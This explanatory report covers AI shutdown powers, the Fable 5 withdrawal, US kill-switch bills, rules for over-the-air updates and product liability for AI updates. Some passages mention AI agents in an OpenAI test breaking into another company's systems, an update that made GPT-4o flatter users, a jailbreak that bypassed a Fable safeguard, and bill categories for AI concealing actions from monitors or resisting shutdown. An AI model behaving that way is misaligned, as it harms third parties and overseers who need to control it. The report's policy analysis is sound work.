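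Fable returned with another safety filter. In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer that chose Fable for debugging might therefore have some of that work done by a model it did not choose. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could not rely on having it back on 1 July, because Anthropic promised only to restore it there as quickly as possible.

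### The state used the vendor's switch

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access rather than disconnecting a server or blocking a website itself, so Anthropic's technical controls determined how far the shutdown went. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic could exclude an account but could not sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

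If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality, it could have complied by cutting off only foreign users, which would have spared American customers. But it would have had to collect sensitive information from everyone. Officials would also have had one less reason to hesitate before giving similar orders, because a ban on foreign users would no longer have stopped work at American companies.

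The order worked so quickly because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers the models ran on. It would have been much less effective against a copy in a closed network like those at issue in the company's dispute with the Department of War, where Anthropic had no way to shut the model down.

A government can also influence access without a formal order. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman said the process was not quite what his company considered optimal. Customers who had planned to use the model could not appeal, because they did not yet have access and the government had not issued an order.

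### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit shutdown power. The bill was prompted by an incident that month in which AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also cited the Fable case, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

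The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operated such a system, offered it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This could include a large reseller as well as a model's maker. The act would not cover the wholesaler, which only uses the agent.

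Both thresholds have gaps. If the price of computing halved, a system that once cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and could fall outside the law. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which might correct this. Ansari objects more generally to thresholds based on training, because a model can become more capable after training if it gets more computing time per task or better tools.

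The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 had no revenue in 2025 because Anthropic had not yet released it. If each model counts as a separate system, the law would not have covered Fable in June 2026. A court might instead count the revenue of the whole Claude family, but the bill does not settle which reading is correct.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down entirely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which could be any of the following outside structured testing:

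- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

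Only the second of these requires harm. An agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would meet the definition, although any order would still have to be proportionate. But the bill would seldom help a customer whose vendor had deliberately made an agent worse, because the agent would be doing what its developer intended.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to respond, including by taking any of the shutdown measures, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

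The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill gives customers notice but no appeal of their own, and it sets no expiry date for orders.

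Breaking the act's ordinary requirements could cost a company up to $2 million a day. Breaking the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of penalties would equal the $500 million in the revenue test. A minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery.

The act probably would not have covered either of the events its sponsors cited. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July break-in began inside a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The act excludes such testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. In the Fable case, Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but Fable had not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused mass harm. An emergency order would require that an incident had already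 occurred, so a jailbreak that might help an attacker later would probably not be enough. Even with the act in force, the government might still have needed export law in June.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January.

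### Other proposals

Three further bills would give control of the kill switch to different parties. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

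Paul's question is a good objection to a broad mandate. Lieu's thresholds partly address it, because they would not cover the maker of a small prescription program. But if that program leased its model from a covered company, an order to shut down the model would stop the program anyway.

On 24 September Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to Targeted News Service.

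The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, addresses customers' control over the agents in their systems. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that many organisations don't know how many agents they are running, because employees can start them and suppliers can embed them in other software. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring what it does and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents.

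| Bill | Who would hold the switch | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Vendor, under government orders in an emergency | An account, a pattern of use or a whole system |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Vendor | An advanced model sold in the US |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | Developer would have to install it | An AI system |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation where the agent runs | An agent's access to that organisation's systems |

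The wholesaler would gain most directly from Gottheimer's standards. If they spread to private companies, it could expect better tools for listing its agents and cutting off their access, even when the vendor's stop button failed. Lieu's bill would help with dangers that no single customer can handle, such as a model misbehaving in thousands of companies at once. The two would work well together, since a government order can stop the model while each customer stops whatever the agent left running.

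In Britain, members of the House of Lords have also called for a kill switch, but the government refused. A British order could require vendors to stop serving customers in the country, but it might not stop a model whose maker and servers were both abroad.

### Safety device or single point of failure

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The answers matter because a central shutdown lets one decision reach every customer, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

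The safety argument for letting vendors shut down leased agents is that they can do it quickly and for every customer at once. If a hosted model turns out to help attackers or ignore its instructions, the vendor can withdraw it and bring it back after fixing it, as Anthropic did with Fable. The vendor doesn't have to ask each customer to install anything. A seller can keep a similar power over a product that stays connected, as John Deere did with the stolen farm machines, but not over a disconnected copy.

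Makers cannot recall or repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports Lieu's view that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. Lieu said people can change these models however they want after release. A company that hosted an open-weight model and met both thresholds might still have to be able to stop its own service, but stopping it would not affect the downloaded copies.

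This limits what a central shutdown can achieve even against hosted models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Withdrawing Fable could not take that ability away from an attacker who already had a copy of Kimi. A shutdown therefore prevents only the harm that people could do with the withdrawn model but not with the models that remain. That harm may be large if the model is far ahead of its rivals, and close to zero for a task that older models can already do.

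Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Governments might reasonably want somebody other than the vendor to do the scoring.

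Ansari surveys twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but it works only if the company running the model cooperates. A central switch is therefore most reliable when the company controlling it would obey a shutdown order anyway. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

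One argument against a central switch is that it would harm customers who did nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers each lease an agent that stops working one day in a hundred. If the agents fail independently, about ten are down on a typical day, and more than 30 almost never are. If they all use the same model and fail together, all 1,000 are down on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. The average is the same, but failing together is much worse. Ten wholesalers can hire temporary bookkeepers or ask their suppliers to wait a day, but a thousand would be competing for the same bookkeepers, and their unpaid suppliers might be unable to pay their own bills.

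A shutdown can also be a mistake, in which case customers bear the cost and no harm is prevented. If p is the probability that the danger is real, H the harm a shutdown would prevent and C what the shutdown costs customers, then stopping the model is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. Suppose the harm would be €1 billion and each day without the model costs customers €40 million. If a repair takes one day, the shutdown is justified when the chance of real danger exceeds 4%. If it takes 19 days, the cost is €760 million and the chance has to exceed 76%. Officials may not know in advance how long a repair will take, which is a good reason to make every shutdown order expire unless they renew it.

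A vendor's central shutdown switch is also an attractive target. An attacker who took it over could stop every customer's agents without breaking into any customer's systems, and an employee could stop them all by mistake. A vendor can reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve a general shutdown, but this slows the response in a real emergency.

These dangers already exist, which makes them a weaker argument against Lieu's bill. The vendor of a hosted model can stop it for everyone, whether or not a law requires it to keep that ability, and the Fable order showed that the government can force it to do so under older powers. The bill would add a second legal way to force a shutdown, with a notice requirement and a right of appeal. It would leave the older powers in place, so officials could still use export law if they found the new procedure inconvenient.

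The harm from a mistaken order depends largely on whether it has to stop the whole model. Anthropic eventually fixed Fable with a filter that targeted one technique and didn't affect most other work. An order to restrict cybersecurity tasks while Anthropic built that filter would have inconvenienced programmers, but a business using Fable to check invoices could have kept working.

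## How over-the-air updates are regulated

The filter that let Fable return was a remote update, and customers got it whether they wanted it or not. Makers of cars, medical devices and connected household goods also update their products remotely, but regulators have decided which of those updates need permission, who must be told about them and what must happen when one goes wrong.

### Cars: approving the way a maker updates

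In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of car before the maker may sell it. Software updates complicate this system because a car that passed its tests with one steering program may run a different one a year later. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021) explains that the UN's rules are meant to keep the software in line with the original approval.

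*UN Regulation No. 156* covers the carmaker as well as the car. The carmaker must have a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking, delivering and recording updates. The carmaker must be able to identify every software version, find the cars an update is meant for, and trace the update's effects on other systems. For each update, it must record the purpose, the functions the update may affect, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

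Vehicle approval authorities audit these procedures. In Britain, VCA assesses a maker's management system and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Its Dutch counterpart, RDW, issues certificates valid for up to three years, keeps checking the maker during that time and can withdraw a certificate early, according to RDW's *Software updates*. A certified maker can send out updates without seeking approval again, as long as they don't change the car's approved characteristics.

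*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a similar system for cyber security. The maker must keep monitoring cars after registration and deal with serious threats within a reasonable time. A maker that loses its security certificate may also lose the approvals of the cars concerned. Under Regulation 156, however, vehicle approvals remain valid when the update certificate expires.

In the EU, the update rules have covered all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since 7 July 2026, they have also covered new complete vehicles if the maker changes approved characteristics after registration.

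### One steering update

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to steer more firmly when they drift out of a lane. UN Regulation 79 covers steering, so in Zastrow's example the approved steering software has the identifier R79SWIN 0023. This identifier refers to all the software relevant to the steering approval, regardless of how many control units it runs on.

The maker must first work out whether the old test results still apply to the car, whether the update adds a new function, and whether other systems, such as the brakes, depend on the part it alters. Firmer steering affects the approval, so the maker goes back to the authority, which can accept that the car still complies or ask for another test report. If the authority agrees, it extends the steering certificate, and the identifier becomes R79SWIN 0024. The maker then tells the authorities that it may install 0024 on cars already on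 the road.

Before installation, the maker must be able to tell the user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if something goes wrong. If installing the update during a journey could be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation is finished. Some updates need a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, and can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process. If the installation fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

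At the car's next periodic inspection, an inspector can read the identifier through the diagnostic port and check that the authorities have approved it.

If the maker had only corrected an error that did not affect the approval, the identifier would have stayed at 0023, and an owner who read it would not notice the change. Several slightly different programs can share an identifier because it tracks the car's legal status. The maker's register would still list the old and new versions, and the authority could ask to see the register.

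The duty to restore is also narrow, because it applies only when an update fails or stops halfway. It does not help an owner whose car handles worse after a steering update installs correctly. A similar duty for AI would not have covered OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which also installed without a fault.

A broad definition weakens the duty to inform. The maker must show that the "vehicle user" can be informed, and that term includes the maker's own authorised employees as well as drivers and owners. The required contents, such as instructions for carrying out the update safely, suggest that the drafters had drivers in mind, but a maker could argue that informing its own employees is enough.

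### The amendments of 2026

The original regulation set rules for software identifiers only where a vehicle type used them. An amendment, the 01 series, made the identifiers mandatory, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises papers on vehicle rules. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the amendment in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. No country objected within six months, so it became binding on 4 June 2026 for every country that applies the regulation (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156*, 2026).

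A paper for the working group's June session set out how the duty should apply to cars already on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a maker would assign an identifier to every system approval it assesses during an update, unless it plans no software updates for that system.

The change has been hard to carry out. An identifier for steering is of little use unless the steering regulation refers to it, so the group has proposed additions to about a dozen other regulations, including those for brakes and lane-keeping. In February the carmakers' association OICA doubted that this would add much and warned that the regulations might refer to each other in a circle. In September Japan asked whether makers could send updates that affect an approval under a regulation that does not yet mention the identifier. It also asked whether authorities in other countries could see a maker's register.

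Countries also disagree about who should supervise a maker. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made it hard to assess problems and enforce the rules. Germany wanted a single authority to do both. Industry groups objected that a company working with several authorities would then need several approvals of the same system, and the September meeting ended without agreement. The group's draft programme, which runs to November 2029, lists sorting updates into categories as possible work.

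### Recalls without a trip to the garage

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles instead of obtaining type approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after a problem appears. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days, then notify owners and provide a free remedy.

These duties arise from the defect, so they apply even if the maker can repair every car remotely overnight. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect the lights of emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. NHTSA wrote to ask why, noting that an update that mitigates a safety defect requires a recall notice. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong". A recall filing gives the public a record of the defect and lets the regulator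 examine the remedy, even if the word is a poor fit for a repair that doesn't require owners to bring in their cars.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there. The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had been investigating crashes since August 2021 and believed the system did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not accept this but agreed to the recall. Its update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

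NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 reported crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and NHTSA's early tests of repaired cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.

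In a letter to Tesla the following month, NHTSA mentioned 20 crashes of repaired cars. That could be half as many as the same cars would have had with the old software, or just as many. To tell whether the update had helped, the regulator needed data on how far the cars had driven and how drivers had behaved before and after it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address related problems, which made it harder to isolate the recall's effect. The wholesaler has the same difficulty when its vendor changes the filters and the harness in one week.

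Waymo's robotaxis show how the recall rules apply to a product that people use without owning. In December 2025 the company filed a recall of the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo runs the fleet itself, so it could install the correction quickly without persuading any owner, and it had done so in November, before it filed. Control of the fleet did not ensure that the fix was right, however. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

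American law requires a leasing company that receives a recall notice for a car to forward it to the person leasing the car within ten days. A similar rule would suit resold agents. Unless a contract requires it, HubSpot does not have to pass on a warning from OpenAI to the businesses that use HubSpot's agents.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale, and reviews it again before the maker changes it significantly. For software that improves with more data, each retraining could require a new application. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

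Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a device maker's plan for changing its software should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough for the maker to verify. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release the software. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The plan also has to state whether a change will reach every device or adapt the software to one hospital.

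Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version passes three tests on scans it has never seen. For the first two tests, the plan uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which is approximately

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

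where p is the share of scans the software judged correctly and n is the number of scans. This prevents the company from passing on the strength of a lucky result. The first retrained version scores as follows:

| Test | Minimum in the plan | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds bleeding in 500 affected scans | Lower end at 90% | 465 found (93.0%), lower end 90.8% | Pass |
| Clears 1,000 healthy scans | Lower end at 85% | 880 cleared (88.0%), lower end 86.0% | Pass |
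| Finds bleeding in 60 affected scans from one older make of scanner | 85% found | 50 found (83.3%) | Fail |

The company cannot release this version under the plan, even though the software passes both of the larger tests. It also cannot drop the third test on its own, because changing the plan generally requires the FDA's approval. It adds more scans from the older machines to the training data and tries again with a fresh test set. This time the software finds 54 of 60 and passes all three tests, so the company can release it without a new application, update the instructions and tell hospitals how the performance has changed.

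If the company also wanted the software to detect skull fractures, it would have to apply again, because the plan covers only better performance at the same job. Congress also guarded against gradual drift. When a rival seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent, the FDA has to compare that product with the originally cleared version, without any changes made under the plan. The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for changes that a provider determined in advance.

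Under such a plan, the maker must decide what counts as a good update before it sees the results. But a plan can include only tests somebody thought of, so it would have stopped the GPT-4o update that flattered users only if OpenAI had thought to test for flattery.

### Connected products: duties for every maker

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, from doorbells to accounting programs. It excludes medical devices, cars and some other products that have their own rules. It generally doesn't require prior approval from an authority, and makers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance.

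Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, with a clear and easy way to opt out. Users must also be told about available updates and be able to postpone them. The act's preamble recognises that automatic updates may not suit industrial plants and professional networks, where a badly timed installation could interrupt work. CrowdStrike's faulty file caused disruption of this kind at great expense.

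The act also requires makers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Otherwise a customer who wanted a security hole closed might also have to accept a redesigned menu or the loss of a function. Security updates are normally free, though a company that orders custom-made software can agree to other terms.

Makers have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release, or until the end of the support period if that is later. However, makers may stop fixing older versions of a program if users can move to the latest one without paying for it or for changes to their own systems. A customer can then keep the old version,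 but without new security fixes.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess higher-risk products |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including those on updates and support |

When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users. These reporting duties cover products already on the market, whereas most other requirements will apply only to products that makers sell from December 2027 or substantially modify after that date.

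Whether the act covers an agent depends on how the customer gets it. A coding agent that runs on the customer's computer is probably a product, and the vendor's servers can count as part of it if the program cannot work without them. A customer who reaches the same model only through a web page may be using a service that the act does not cover. The vendor could therefore owe update duties to the first customer but not the second, even when both are affected by the same change to the same weights.

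### Which rules would fit an agent

None of these rules was written for a general-purpose agent, but some could apply to one with little alteration:

| Rule | Source | Fit with a leased agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | UN Regulation 156 | Good, if it covers every layer |
| Notice before an update | UN Regulation 156 | Good, except for urgent security fixes |
| No update at a dangerous moment | UN Regulation 156 | Good for short tasks |
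| Audit of the update process | UN Regulation 156 | Good, but says little about results |
| Classes of change | UN Regulation 156, FDA plans | Partial, because effects are hard to predict |
| Return to the previous version | UN Regulation 156 | Partial, because the trigger is too narrow |
| Public report of a defect | US recall law | Partial, because "defect" needs a definition |
| Security updates apart from features | Cyber Resilience Act | Poor for weights and filters |
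| Approval of a fixed function | UN rules, FDA plans | Fails unless the agent has one narrow job |

An identifier is the easiest of these to adopt. A car's steering number covers all the software behind that function, and an agent's number could likewise cover its weights, instructions, filters and harness. Users of Claude Code would then have seen the number change three times in March and April 2026, and could have compared those dates with their complaints. The number would have to appear in the record of each task, since vendors often give different customers different versions during a gradual release. It should also change with every alteration, unlike the steering number.

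A hosted agent, however, has no equivalent of the diagnostic port. An inspector can connect to a car and read what it is running, while the wholesaler sees only the number that the vendor's server sends. An auditor with access to the vendor's release records could check the number against them. Even a number reported honestly would not have revealed the routing fault of August 2025, because Anthropic did not know that requests were going to the wrong servers.

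Giving notice would take little work, because the vendor already knows the purpose of an update before releasing it. For an urgent security fix, the vendor could send the explanation a few days later, when it would no longer help attackers. The rule against updating a car in motion also makes sense for agents. An agent that has paid 40 of 60 suppliers should finish the batch before its harness changes, or at least stop at a point from which the new version can continue. For tasks that run for several days, the vendor would have to keep the old version running in parallel, at some expense.

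Updates are harder to classify for agents than for cars. The car rules classify an update by whether it affects an approved characteristic, which engineers can usually determine for steering. Agent vendors have been poor at predicting the effects of updates, and would probably have classified both the GPT-4o update and Claude Code's word limits as minor. It would be safer to classify an update by which parts of the agent it changes. Any change to the weights, or to the rules on when an agent must ask for approval, could count as major however small its expected effect.

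The Cyber Resilience Act's separation of security updates from feature updates works for ordinary code, including most of a harness, but not when the security problem is the agent's behaviour. Anthropic could not have provided the protection of Fable's new filter without interrupting harmless debugging, because the same filter did both. Similarly, retraining the weights to resist fraudulent instructions can change how the agent reads honest invoices.

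A duty to restore the previous version would have to cover updates that install correctly but perform badly. The vendor would keep the previous version ready for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and customers could return to it unless it was unsafe. This would be easier for hosted agents than for cars, because the vendor can redirect requests without physical access to a customer's device.

To cover AI agents, recall law would need a standard other than a safety defect, since an agent that pays the wrong suppliers endangers nobody's life. Lawmakers could set thresholds, such as a fault that corrupts completed work or causes unauthorised payments. Slow investigations are a more serious obstacle. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its inquiry. At the rate OpenAI was updating GPT-4o, it would have replaced eleven versions in that time.

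Approval in the original sense fails because a general-purpose agent has no fixed function. The steering regulation can specify what steering must do, but nobody can write the equivalent for a product that checks invoices for one customer, writes code for another and plans a conference for a third. If a regulator picked 1,000 tasks and ran each 685 times per version, enough to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 85%, every update would require 685,000 runs. About 25 of the tasks would appear to get worse by chance, and the results would not show how the agent performs on any other task.

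The seller of an agent with only one job, such as handling invoices, could however write a change plan like the one for brain scans, with minimum pass rates for routine invoices, foreign invoices and credit notes. But if the seller leases the model from another company, that company may change something the plan doesn't cover. Unless the model's maker promises not to change the relevant layers, the seller would have to repeat the tests after every change, including changes it learns about late.

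Regulators of self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem, because nobody can list every situation on a road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft rules on automated driving rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits agents better than a fixed list of tests, but it puts more trust in the company, which writes the safety case and collects most of the data. An auditor visiting OpenAI in April 2025 would have found tests, expert reviewers and a release approval process in use.

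### What the owner may refuse

Makers owe nearly all of these duties to a regulator. Regulation 156 covers in some detail what a car's user should be able to learn, but its requirements for updates don't include a right to decline an update or undo it later. A maker could remove a feature that owners liked and still follow the procedure, as long as it explained the removal in the notice and kept within the approval. The hospital that uses the brain-scan software receives new instructions but has no say in the retraining.

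The main exception is the Cyber Resilience Act's opt-out, which lets users choose when to update. But it applies to security updates, which a sensible customer is least likely to refuse. American recall law gives vehicle owners a free repair, and a private owner can generally ignore the notice and keep driving. Neither option means much for a hosted agent, because the customer has no local copy to leave unchanged.

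Regulators favor installing updates over giving each owner a veto because a car with bad brakes can kill someone other than its owner, and a hacked doorbell can be used in an attack on a stranger. This argument is weaker when an update mainly affects the customer's own work. If the vendor makes the invoice agent faster and less thorough, no third party is in danger, and the wholesaler pays for the mistakes. Under the car rules, the wholesaler would learn what had changed and when, but it would still need a clause in its contract to keep the slower agent.

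## Who answers for harm after an update

If the vendor changed the agent despite such a clause and the wholesaler lost money, the wholesaler would want somebody to answer for it. That can mean finding out who caused the loss, deciding who must pay for it, or making somebody explain what happened.

Different parties may cause the harm, explain it, produce records of it and pay compensation for it. A programmer who introduces a bug causes the harm, but an injured customer normally claims from the programmer's employer. In April 2026 Anthropic explained how three of its changes had made Claude Code worse, but any compensation it owed customers depended on their contracts. A bank may have to produce records of a fraudulent payment that it didn't cause and doesn't have to refund.

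An AI agent cannot compensate the people it harms. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on the law of agency, points out that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it cannot make agreements or hold property. The people it deals with have to hold a company behind it responsible, and which company depends on whose name it acts in. An airline's booking agent acts for the airline, even while it helps a traveller. The invoice agent pays from the wholesaler's account in the wholesaler's name, so suppliers and the bank will treat its payments as the wholesaler's own.

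### Liability and control

The wholesaler may then try to recover its loss from whoever controlled the part that failed. Mayer Brown recommends that contracts "align responsibility with control", so that a party with both the right and the practical ability to make a decision bears more of the risk. This seems fair, and it encourages the party best placed to prevent a loss to do so.

The principle works well when one decision causes the harm. If an integrator sets up the agent to skip the delivery check, the integrator should pay for the false invoices that get through. If the wholesaler insisted on a model that the integrator had advised against, the integrator can reasonably ask not to be held responsible for that model's mistakes.

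The principle is harder to apply when the harm results from several decisions. For example, a model maker's update might make its model more trusting of emails, while the integrator's harness passes suppliers' emails straight to the model and the wholesaler lets the agent make small payments without approval. A fraudulent email could then lead to a payment that any of the three could have prevented by choosing differently. Each controls only its own part. The principle makes all three responsible but does not determine how much of the loss each should bear. Mayer Brown accepts that the principle will often be difficult to apply, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the quality of the customer's data, on unwritten rules and on changes to other companies' models.

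Responsibility should depend partly on whether the model maker announced its update. If it did not, it should bear more of the loss, because it knew about the change and the other two could not adjust to something they had not heard of. If the maker warned its customers and the wholesaler ignored the warning, more of the loss should stay with the wholesaler.

A contract can also make a party liable for decisions over which its control is mostly nominal. If the wholesaler is liable for every payment its staff approve, that includes the large majority they approve without a close look. This may still be reasonable, since the wholesaler decides how many clerks to employ, but it gives the vendor little reason to make the agent's recommendations easier to check.

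### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) writes a version of the principle into law. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive treats software as a product, even when customers only access it over the internet, and treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive can therefore cover a hosted agent that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

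A manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. The test is technical ability, so a vendor's promise never to alter a pinned model does not end its control.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product left its hands. It now loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update, and that cause was within its control. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes this as a softening of the old rule that judged a product as it was when it went on sale.

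Holding vendors liable for missing safety updates may make it harder for customers to stay on a pinned version. A vendor that leaves an old model running without security fixes risks having to pay for the consequences, and it can reduce that risk by retiring old versions sooner or updating them without asking.

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while it controlled the product. This defence could become important for AI because vendors often cannot predict what an update will do, but a vendor would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that it failed to predict it. The defence would have been weak for the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that something was wrong before its release. The European Union also states in the directive's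 preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

### Whose losses count

Suppose the wholesaler leases a warehouse robot, and a remote update makes it take corners faster. The robot knocks a shelf over onto a clerk.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's broken foot and lost wages | Yes | Personal injury |
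| Clerk's own phone, used at home and at work | Yes | Only purely professional property is excluded |
| Family photos on the phone | Yes, unless there is a free backup | Private data |
| Files on the phone used partly for work | No | The exclusion for data is wider than the one for property |
| Crushed stock | No | The wholesaler's business property |
| Orders lost while the warehouse is closed | No | Purely financial loss |
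| The robot | No | It is the defective product |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, or somebody who has taken over an individual's claim, such as an insurer that has already paid that person. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of what a business would lose from a bad update. It also excludes some losses of private individuals. If a consumer's agent sends €5,000 to a fraudster, the consumer probably cannot recover the money under these rules, because the loss didn't involve injury or damage to property.

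When control is split between companies, the directive does not require the victim to work out each one's share of the compensation. If the robot's maker leases its model from another company and the model is the faulty part, both companies are liable. The clerk can claim the full amount from either, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. The model's maker avoids liability only if it proves one of the defences, for example that the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions caused the fault. The wholesaler's poor choice of shelving would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the clerk, though carelessness by the clerk might.

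The law also treats an integrator as the manufacturer of a changed product if it substantially changes the product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it to use. A company that retrains an open-weight model for the robot and sells the result should expect to be treated as the manufacturer.

Nor can a vendor exclude this liability in its terms.

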